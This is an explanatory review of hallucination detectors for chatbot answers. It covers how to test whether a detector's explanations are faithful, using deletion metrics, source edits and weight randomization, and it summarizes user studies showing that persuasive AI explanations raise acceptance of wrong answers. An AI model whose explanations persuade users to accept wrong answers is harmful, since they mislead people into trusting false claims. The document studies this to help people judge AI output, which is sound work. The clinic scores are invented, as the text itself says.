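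In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can add the same concept in unrelated settings. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. A detector that read only the neuron's strength could not distinguish the two settings, so a neuron with a clear output could still be an ambiguous warning sign.

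Even if people can read individual neurons, there may be too many for a short explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The measurement doesn't test whether each neuron has a single function, so it doesn't refute Cammarata's main claim. But it suggests that reading everything a model computes about a single token would be impractical.

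A detector needs far less than full decomposition, since it can select the few hundred units that best predict errors. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved from that long-term goal towards research with nearer-term uses in safety, including monitoring models through their internal activations.

The closest test of neurons as detectors concerns harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. For hallucinations, a fairer comparison would use the same labels, selection method and additive model for neurons as for RAGLens's features. If the neurons did as well as those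 features, the clinic could leave out the SAE, but it would still have to check whether the neurons' names were right.

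## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true to the detector?

Suppose the clinic is choosing between two detectors. Both return 0.87 for the chatbot's sentence about Dr Lee, and both add the rationale "The passage gives no age for Dr Lee". One of them, the evidence detector, reacts to the missing age. The other, the length detector, has learned only that longer answers are more often wrong, and it would return 0.87 for any answer of twelve words. The rationale is equally plausible from either detector, and it is right about the passage, but it is faithful only to the evidence detector. When checking later answers, the length detector will flag a long answer that the passage fully supports and pass a short invention such as "Dr Lee is 34".

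Reading the rationale can't settle which detector the clinic has. A developer has to change the answer, the passage or the detector and see what happens. These are invented scores for both detectors:

| What the detector reads | Evidence detector | Length detector |
|---|---|---|
| The original passage and answer (12 words) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| The answer without "at the age of 34" (7 words) | 0.14 | 0.30 |
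| The answer without "in 2015" (10 words) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| The answer with "after completing training in Leeds" in place of the age (12 words) | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| The original answer and a passage that gives Dr Lee's age as 34 (12 words) | 0.12 | 0.87 |

### Removing the cited words

Two common tests use the words that an explanation cites. If f(x) is the score of the full answer and r is the set of cited words, then

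comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

If an explanation is true to the detector, removing the words it cites should lower the score a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should leave the score almost unchanged, so sufficiency should be close to zero.

For the evidence detector, citing "at the age of 34" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.87 − 0.14 = 0.73. To measure sufficiency, the developer deletes "in 2015" but keeps "Dr Lee joined the clinic", so that there is still a sentence to score. Sufficiency is then 0.87 − 0.80 = 0.07. An explanation that cited "in 2015" instead would get 0.07 for comprehensiveness and 0.73 for sufficiency, so the age correctly does better on both tests.

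The same explanation also does fairly well with the length detector, with a comprehensiveness of 0.57 and a sufficiency of 0.18. Deleting the age shortens the answer, so the score falls for a reason unrelated to age. A developer can catch this by deleting five other words instead. "Dr Lee at the age of 34" should still get a high score from the evidence detector, but the length detector would return 0.30 again.

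An explanation can also score well on both measures by citing too much. If it cites the whole answer, sufficiency is zero and comprehensiveness is near its maximum, but the patient learns nothing. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of similar length.

A different problem is that when an answer has two errors, deleting one may barely change the score. If the chatbot had also invented a birthplace, either error alone might keep the score at 0.85. Deleting the age would then lower the score by only 0.02, even though the age alone was enough to get the answer flagged. The same thing happens when two words carry the same information, as "age" and "34" can.

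Comprehensiveness is also a poor way to compare attribution methods. For a single phrase, measuring comprehensiveness is the same calculation as attribution by deletion, so deletion would score higher than LIME or gradients almost by definition.

Rationales are harder to test this way because they don't always quote the answer. Someone has to decide whether "The passage gives no age" refers to "34" or the whole phrase, and the choice changes the result.

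### Editing the answer or the source

The passage has no age to delete, so a developer can add one instead. If the passage gives Dr Lee's age as 34, a detector that was reacting to the missing age should pass the answer. The length detector still returns 0.87, because the answer hasn't changed. Replacing the age in the answer with a supported phrase of the same length also distinguishes the two detectors.

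Such edits need a control, because adding an age also makes the passage longer and puts another number in it. The developer could add "aged 41", which changes the passage just as much but doesn't support the answer. If the rationale is faithful, the score should fall with "aged 34" and stay high with "aged 41".

Xiong and colleagues used this design in three case studies of RAGLens, the detector built from named features. They tested feature 37877 of Llama-3.1-8B, whose name refers to precise numbers that the retrieved passages don't support. In one case, a news article said that eligibility for a military medal started on 1 January but didn't give a year, and the generated summary added "2021". When they changed the date in the article to 2023, the feature stayed highly active on the summary's date. When they changed it to 2021, the feature's value dropped. They got the same pattern with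 a restaurant's Saturday opening hours.

The third case was an answer about making sweets that gave the wrong temperature for one stage of cooking. The feature's value dropped when Xiong and colleagues made the source agree with the answer. It also dropped when they removed both the passages and the instruction to rely on them, so either removal could have caused the second drop. The researchers conclude that the feature responds to numbers that the retrieved text doesn't support, rather than to hallucinations in general. If so, the feature might stay inactive when the clinic's search returned nothing, even though every number in the answer would be unsupported.

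The edits are good evidence that the name fits in these cases. However, Xiong and colleagues picked examples in which the feature was already highly active on a hallucination, and they report no totals. They also measured the feature rather than the detector's score. A developer could apply the method to a whole verdict. In the invented RAGLens sum for Dr Lee, the score would be 0.18 without the contribution from "unsupported number". If adding the age to the passage lowered the score only to 0.60, the feature had probably not responded as its name implies. If the score fell to 0.08, some of the features under "other" were probably also reacting to the missing age.

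Edits can test only causes somebody has thought of. Adding the age to the passage would show that the length detector's rationale is unfaithful, but it would not show that length is the real reason.

### Randomizing the weights

A developer can also test an explanation method by replacing the detector's learned weights with random numbers and producing explanations for the same text again. Highlights that stay the same can't reflect anything the detector learned. For example, a program that highlights every number in an answer might impress users, but its highlights would be the same however the detector changed.

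A design in which a large model explains a small classifier's flags is bound to fail this test, because the large model receives only the text and the flag. If the developer replaced the classifier with one that flagged sentences at random, the large model would explain the same flag just as confidently.

The test is less informative for a language model that writes both the label and the rationale, because random weights would turn the rationale into gibberish. Training a copy of the detector on shuffled labels might work better. If the copy's rationales were just as convincing, the original's rationales would be poor evidence of how it decides.

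Passing the test proves little. An explanation can depend on the detector's weights and still describe their effect wrongly.

### Predicting new verdicts

Someone who understands a detector should be able to predict what it will do next. To test this, researchers show readers the explanations for some verdicts and ask them to predict the verdicts on new answers. The explanations are worth

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

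The comparison with readers who saw no explanations is essential, because a reader can predict many verdicts without knowing anything about how the detector works. Suppose a detector is right about 85 per cent of answers, a reader is right about 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. A reader who judged each answer and assumed that the detector would agree would predict 78 per cent of the verdicts correctly.

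Test cases are most informative when different explanations lead to different predictions. After ten rationales about missing facts, for example, readers would wrongly expect the length detector to pass a long, well-supported answer. The cases must also be new, because a rationale for a flag reveals the verdict on its own case.

The training reward for FaithLens looks similar, but it depends on whether a weaker model that reads the explanation finds the correct label, not on whether it predicts FaithLens's own verdict, right or wrong.

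The choice of reader also affects the result. When Si and colleagues replaced the weak reader with the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the average quality rating of FaithLens's explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5 out of 100. The stronger model could probably find the correct label even when the explanation was bad, so bad explanations earned the reward too. Readers can also fail to predict a detector's verdict from a perfectly faithful explanation. For example, the full set of 1,000 RAGLens curves describes the final calculation exactly, but nobody could apply it by hand.

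As the previous section described, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5 predict the strength of a single feature, 22790, from its name, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual strength. GPT-5 did not have to predict whether RAGLens would flag an answer. Each example came with the feature's three most active tokens highlighted, which made the task easier. Eight of the 24 examples were also among those that activated the feature most, and including many extreme cases tends to raise a correlation. With so few examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.85.

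### What the published evaluations measured

The developers of five detectors evaluated the detectors' explanations, but mostly in other ways. Earlier sections covered four of these detectors. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fifth, which was trained to check answers about images. It marks the words that are wrong, labels each error as one of 12 types, and explains what is wrong and how to correct it.

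| System | Design | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEA Explain | Ratings of 20 explanations on four criteria, from 1 to 5 | 4.85, 4.15 and 3.15 as the hallucinations became slighter | Plausibility |
| HalluScope | Three annotators rated 50 explanations from 1 to 5 | 3.89 on average | Plausibility |
| HalluScope | A model revised its answers with different kinds of feedback | 81.2% correct with explanations, 79.4% with marks and error types only | Usefulness to a model |
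| HuDEx | GPT-4o rated factuality and clarity, for a total out of 6 | 4.53 to 4.82 on four datasets | Plausibility |
| FaithLens | GPT-4.1 rated readability, helpfulness and informativeness out of 100 | 90.4 on average | Plausibility |
| FaithLens | Three students compared 120 explanations with GPT-4o's | More informative in 47% of cases, less in 12% | Plausibility |
| RAGLens | Edits to the source in three cases | One feature responded mostly as its name implies | Faithfulness of one feature's name |
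| RAGLens | GPT-5 predicted one feature's strength in 24 examples | Correlation of 0.67 | Faithfulness of one feature's name |

Some of these ratings measured slightly more than plausibility, because several criteria also covered the explanation's factual accuracy. But a rater who compares an explanation with the source can find only mistakes about the answer, not about how the detector reached its verdict. Both detectors in the clinic example would get full marks for the explanation "The passage gives no age for Dr Lee".

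Such ratings are still useful in cases like KEA Explain, a program that compares graphs of facts. Haskins and Adams randomly chose 20 flawed news summaries and grouped them by how badly they departed from the original articles. The explanations got worse as the errors became subtler, especially in their level of detail. Haskins and Adams suggest that the program finds fewer conflicting facts to build an explanation from when the error is subtle. Readers are also least likely to spot subtle errors themselves. The sample is tiny, though, averaging about seven summaries per group, and the paper mentions no independent raters, so Haskins and Adams may have rated their own system.

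Researchers could test the faithfulness of KEA Explain's explanations without raters by applying the edits it lists and recalculating the similarity of the graphs. If the corrected answer still fell below the threshold, something other than the listed conflicts had contributed to the flag.

On a five-point scale, HalluScope's annotators gave the explanations 4.61 for how well they drew on the image, 3.67 for "causal accuracy" and 3.38 for how useful their suggested corrections were. For causal accuracy, the annotators judged whether the explanation identified the cause of the hallucination, not the cause of the verdict, so the score does not measure faithfulness to the detector. Jin and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement as good because pairs of them were within one point of each other in 71 to 86 per cent of cases. Two people choosing scores at random would be that close 52 per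 cent of the time.

The ratings also can't show that the explanations had anything to do with the marks. Jin and colleagues' prompt for marking errors tells the model not to add any explanation, so it has to explain the errors separately. The last stage of training rewarded correct marks and error types but not the explanations.

Their revision experiment is better evidence that the explanations are useful. Qwen3-VL-8B first answered 68.8 per cent of 733 questions correctly. After four rounds of feedback that said only that its answer might be wrong, it reached 76.8 per cent. Marking the errors raised this to 77.6, adding the error types to 79.4 and adding explanations to 81.2. The explanations therefore added 13 correct answers, compared with 59 from the bare warning. They helped a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, more on a separate test of image descriptions, where adding them to the marks and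 types cut the share of descriptions containing a hallucination from 28.3 to 20.5 per cent. But a correct explanation would help a model revise its answer even if the detector had flagged the answer for an unrelated reason, such as its length.

Language models did most of the rating of explanations from HuDEx and FaithLens. Lee and colleagues compared HuDEx with Llama 3 70B, which had written some of the explanations HuDEx was trained on. HuDEx had the higher total score on two datasets and the lower on a third (4.63 against 5.04). On factuality alone it scored lower on two of the three, so part of its success came from clearer writing. On a fourth dataset, its explanations scored 4.61, while those supplied with the dataset scored 4.70. HuDEx produces its verdict and its explanation from separate prompts, and these scores don't measure whether the two have the same basis.

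For FaithLens, Si and colleagues rated only explanations of correct verdicts. This leaves out wrong verdicts, where a faithful explanation would be most valuable because it could show a user why the detector had gone wrong. They also repeated GPT-4.1's ratings with GPT-5-mini to check whether GPT-4.1 favoured its own writing. GPT-4.1's readability score fell from 99.8 to 95.3, which they take as a sign of bias. But the scores of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.2 fell by almost as much, so GPT-5-mini may simply be a stricter judge. FaithLens's average stayed at 90.4. The students preferred FaithLens's explanations to GPT-4o's in 43 per cent of cases for helpfulness and 47 per cent for informativeness, and called most of the rest ties. For readability, they preferred GPT-4o's slightly more often.

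None of the five studies compares how faithfully different methods explain the same detector. The closest comparison is between two texts that FaithLens writes before each label, its reasoning and a shorter explanation for the user. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations 90.4 and the reasoning 75.5. A developer who relied on these ratings would show users the explanation, although the reasoning might better reflect how FaithLens reached its verdict.

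A fair comparison of explanation methods would need a detector whose real reasons the researchers already know. They could train one on data in which all the long answers, and no others, are labelled "hallucinated", then check that it flags long answers whatever they contain. They could explain the same verdicts with word attributions, lists of evidence, rationales and named features, and count how often each method reveals that length was responsible. Word attributions would be at a disadvantage because they can't express length. A rationale from a second model would probably cite a factual error whenever that model could find one.

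## Do explanations help people judge AI answers better?

An explanation can describe a detector accurately without helping the patient decide whether to believe the age given for Dr Lee. Explanations help if people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If people accept more of both, they have become more trusting without judging any better, and a questionnaire about trust would not distinguish between these two outcomes.

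Overall accuracy can mislead too, because it depends on how often the AI is right as well as on two acceptance rates:

accuracy = qR + (1 − q)(1 − W),

where q is the share of answers that are right, R is the share of right answers that people accept, and W is the share of wrong answers that they accept. If a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, a patient who believes everything it writes is also right 95 per cent of the time, although R and W are both 100 per cent.

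The same standard applies to a detector, whose users should accept correct flags and dismiss false alarms. But most of the experiments tested explanations of a chatbot's answer, not of a detector's verdict on it. A chatbot's explanation supports the answer, while a rationale for a flag gives reasons to reject it. The results apply most directly to answers that the detector passes, because a rationale such as "The passage supports every claim" also encourages the reader to accept the answer.

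### Explanations that persuade

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The team varied whether each answer was right, came with an explanation and had links to sources. The explanations were the supporting details that chatbots usually add, and the team did not assume these described how the model had reached its answer.

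In the experiment, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People who saw explanations were also more confident, rated the answer's justification more highly and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The experiment did not test rationales for flags, but if they have the same effect, patients will act on more of the correct flags and also on more of the false alarms.

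Highlights that link an answer to its source material can also persuade readers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to tag the key facts in a question and the matching phrases in the answer, so that a page could show each pair in the same colour. They then gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge each answer to a set of arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Only one of the two groups of students saw the highlights.

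The students with highlights accepted 84 per cent of the right answers and 45 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 79 per cent and 28 per cent for the other group. They took 47 seconds per answer, compared with the other group's 62, so they may have checked less.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and they estimate that highlights would improve accuracy overall. By the formula above, that holds if more than about 75 per cent of the answers are right. If a chatbot writes 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, highlights would lead people to accept about 54 more right answers and nine more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do.

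The model that wrote each answer also chose the highlights. A coloured phrase showed that part of the answer was related to the question, but the model could still have reasoned badly from it. A detector that matched the chatbot's sentence with the clinic's passage could mislead the patient in a similar way. It would colour "joined the clinic in 2015" in both texts, and the patient might think the passage supported the whole sentence, including the age. The danger is probably smaller if the highlights are reliable. In Do and Geyer's experiment with biographies, perfectly accurate highlights on the true parts did not change people's accuracy.

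### Do readers notice bad reasons?

Explanations could still protect people from wrong answers if those answers came with visibly bad reasons. The Theta experiment provides some evidence for this. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. The contradictions arose naturally when chatbots wrote the explanations, so the three answers may have differed from the others in other ways.

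A rationale that contradicts itself or the detector's label is a useful warning. A developer who has a second model smooth out the wording without checking the verdict would remove that warning.

Other flaws are harder to see. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture and a short text about a moral situation. A model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", came with them. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the team had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

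| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60 per cent of people missed the omissions, which were also the most common flaw the team found in reasoning from six real models. Some people who seemed to notice an omission may have been guessing, since 15.5 per cent reported an error even in sound reasoning.

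Confident phrases in the reasoning, such as "without doubt", reduced the odds that a person would report an error by about 39 per cent compared with a neutral tone, but hardly affected agreement or trust. A detector's rationale should therefore not sound more certain than its score warrants.

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement makes people examine the reasoning less. Finding an error could also have led people to disagree, because participants looked for errors before they rated their agreement.

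A patient with a one-sentence passage to check against should find errors more easily than someone judging answers to moral questions, which often have no accepted answer. Omissions in the rationale could still cause trouble when a detector passes an answer. For example, the rationale "The passage confirms that Dr Lee joined the clinic in 2015" is true, but a patient could easily overlook that it leaves out the age.

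### Evidence beside the claim

Sources had a better effect than explanations in the Theta experiment. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of such experiments, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest that this is because a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without helping users check it.

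Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested the effect of search results. Their 560 participants each rated the accuracy of nine chatbot answers from 1 to 5. A third of the answers were true, a third contained a minor hallucination and a third a major one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and the last group had to run a search themselves. Everyone then rated the model as a whole. These are the average ratings:

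| Search results | True answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | The model as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| From the person's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

People rated hallucinations as less accurate after seeing search results, whether they ran the search themselves or were given the results. Only their own searches also raised their ratings of true answers, although the supplied results were just as relevant and just as likely to contain the correct answer. The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions.

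People who could judge the answers better also had a lower opinion of the model. A clinic that chose its page design based on patient satisfaction might therefore remove the evidence that helped patients judge the answers.

Supplying people with search results is similar to having a detector show the relevant passage beside a claim, so this finding should carry over fairly well when the passage settles whether the claim is true. About 91 per cent of the result sets contained a correct answer, but for Dr Lee's age there may be nothing to find. Even with good evidence, people rated minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale on average. The experiment also didn't measure how many people would search voluntarily, because the third group had to upload a screenshot of their results.

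In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested explanations closer to a detector's rationale, because they stated what was wrong with an answer. Crowd workers compared two answers to the same question, one based on relevant passages and the other on weaker material or the model's memory alone. They chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the same pair with explanations. The explanations listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a source or named aspects of the topic that the answer had left out. An answer written from memory might carry a note that it "has no traceable origin".

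The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one 27 times with links for individual statements, 23 times with lists of passages and 19 times with notes on missing aspects. This favours a detector that attaches evidence to each claim over one that lists its sources at the end, although the differences are small and each type of explanation was paired with different questions.

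In 135 comparisons, workers did not prefer the better answer even with the explanations. Some liked the weaker one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some thought sources were irrelevant to matters of opinion.

This is an optimistic test of a detector because every explanation was true, whereas a real detector would sometimes attach a warning to the better answer. "Better" referred to the material behind an answer, so an answer from memory could have counted as worse and still been entirely correct. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants reported which answer they trusted more, but didn't have to use it for anything.

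### Arguments for and against

If one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, one remedy is to give both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the two approaches. The participants were high-school graduates, and few of them could solve the problems, which came from a difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

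There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against. The study defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

Because half the answers were wrong, someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of 50 per cent.

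| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People showed the least false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

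Palod and colleagues call the reasoning and the one-sided argument persuasive but not informative and write that both increased false trust, but their figures don't support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the team attributes to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw it judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides, compared with 53.8 per cent for people who saw no explanation. With about 200 judgements per group, that difference could be due to chance.

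The value of giving both sides also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people kept these acceptance rates with a chatbot that got 900 of 1,000 answers right. If they saw arguments on both sides instead of a one-sided argument, they would accept about 11 fewer wrong answers but also reject about 57 more right ones.

Two-sided explanations may suit the flags of a detector that raises many false alarms better than they suit the answers of a reliable chatbot. In the earlier clinic example, only 40 of 135 flags were correct. If patients treated flags as these participants treated answers, they would dismiss about ten more false alarms with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, but also ignore two or three more correct flags. This is only an extrapolation from exam problems.

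For Dr Lee, the detector could show "The passage gives no age" as the reason for the flag, and "The passage is only one sentence long, and another page may give the age" as the reason to doubt it. Part of the second statement could be a fixed note about the detector's weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in three subject areas in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects.

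Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations worked. In 83 per cent of cases, they said that the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. That was the highest figure for any explanation, compared with only 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly.

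### Reasons for a detector's warnings

The experiment closest to the clinic's situation compares a detector's labels alone with a fuller explanation of its warnings. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that scores parts of a chatbot's answer using signals recorded while the model wrote it. The system lists the doubtful parts in order of priority, describes what might be wrong with each and suggests a next step, such as a web search. The comparison version used the same scoring method but only labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

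Eighteen people used both versions to check long answers before passing them to an imagined teammate, with five checks allowed per answer. On average, they used 1.75 of the five checks on statements that contained no error when they had the labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the teammate. They judged 72.5 per cent of the checked statements correctly with U-Lens and 62.5 per cent with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

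U-Lens also ranked its warnings and attached them to smaller pieces of text. Either change could have reduced wasted checks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reasons alone. In interviews, though, 17 of the 18 participants said the descriptions helped them see what was in question, and ten said the system helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page. In the clinic example, "The passage gives no age; check the staff page" would be more useful to the patient than "low support".

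The descriptions probably did not reflect how the detector reached its scores. One participant valued a note that "the location might have been confused", but the scorer used only signals from the generator and the type of text to score individual words and sentences, so it could not have compared locations. The note was still useful because it pointed to something worth checking.

Half of the participants said the descriptions changed or increased their suspicion, which is helpful only if the suspicion is justified. Six worried that following the warnings broke up their reading. One admitted reading the unmarked text less carefully, which is a risk with any detector that misses hallucinations. The study also used answers selected to contain errors, so people might make more unnecessary checks with a chatbot that is usually right.

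### Letting people correct the detector

A detector's explanation can be wrong even when its verdict is right. For instance, the detector might correctly flag the chatbot's sentence because the age is unsupported, but wrongly list the date as unsupported too. A patient who noticed the mistake might dismiss the whole warning.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied a similar problem with classifiers that people can read. A concept bottleneck model first detects which named concepts are present, such as a striped chest in a photograph of a bird. It then calculates its prediction from those concepts alone, much as RAGLens adds up the effects of named features in its final step. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one therefore explained a classifier's own verdicts, although they concerned fraudulent emails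 and two species of sparrow rather than AI answers.

The two studies had 705 participants in all. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. These are the percentages that people classified correctly:

| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

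Someone who always followed the model would have scored 80 per cent, so the concepts added little. Neither version with concepts was significantly better overall than the prediction alone. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the prediction. There was no significant improvement on the birds that the model got wrong.

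When people changed the model's concepts, they mostly did so sensibly. In the bird study, they changed 33 per cent of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5 per cent of those it had got right, and the model then updated its prediction. But in both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on birds to 86 per cent, significantly better than with the prediction alone. The people who remained may have been more motivated, although the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

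In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues also examined cases where the model's prediction was right but some of its concepts were wrong. They used only the bird study because people disagreed too often about which concepts were present in the emails. When participants could not change the concepts, each wrong concept multiplied the odds that they would accept the correct prediction by 0.72. For example, if they accepted 90 per cent of correct predictions with no wrong concepts, they would accept about 82 per cent with two. When they could change the concepts, wrong concepts did not reduce acceptance.

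The evidence for this is weak. The fall among people who could not make changes was not statistically significant on its own. Only the difference between the two groups was significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.042). No item had more than two wrong concepts, so the analysis can't show how people would react to an explanation that was mostly wrong.

Other research also favours explanations that people can act on. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a review of 34 explanation systems in which interactive adaptation contributed most to users' understanding but was used least. They argue that researchers should put less effort into explaining opaque models after the fact and more into verifying what the models produce.

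A clinic could combine the two. Suppose the patient knows that the staff page gives Dr Lee's age as 34. The detector's page could let the patient mark "unsupported number" as wrong and link to the staff page. In the invented RAGLens example, removing that feature's contribution would lower the score from 0.87 to 0.18. The clinic's staff could use the link to check the correction before other patients saw the new score.

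Such a control would work best with features that people can easily judge, such as whether a short passage gives an age or a bird has a striped chest. The concepts in the email study, such as an "operational tone", were vaguer, and people changed only 22 per cent of the wrong ones and 9 per cent of the right ones. Their answers were no more accurate on the emails where they made a change.
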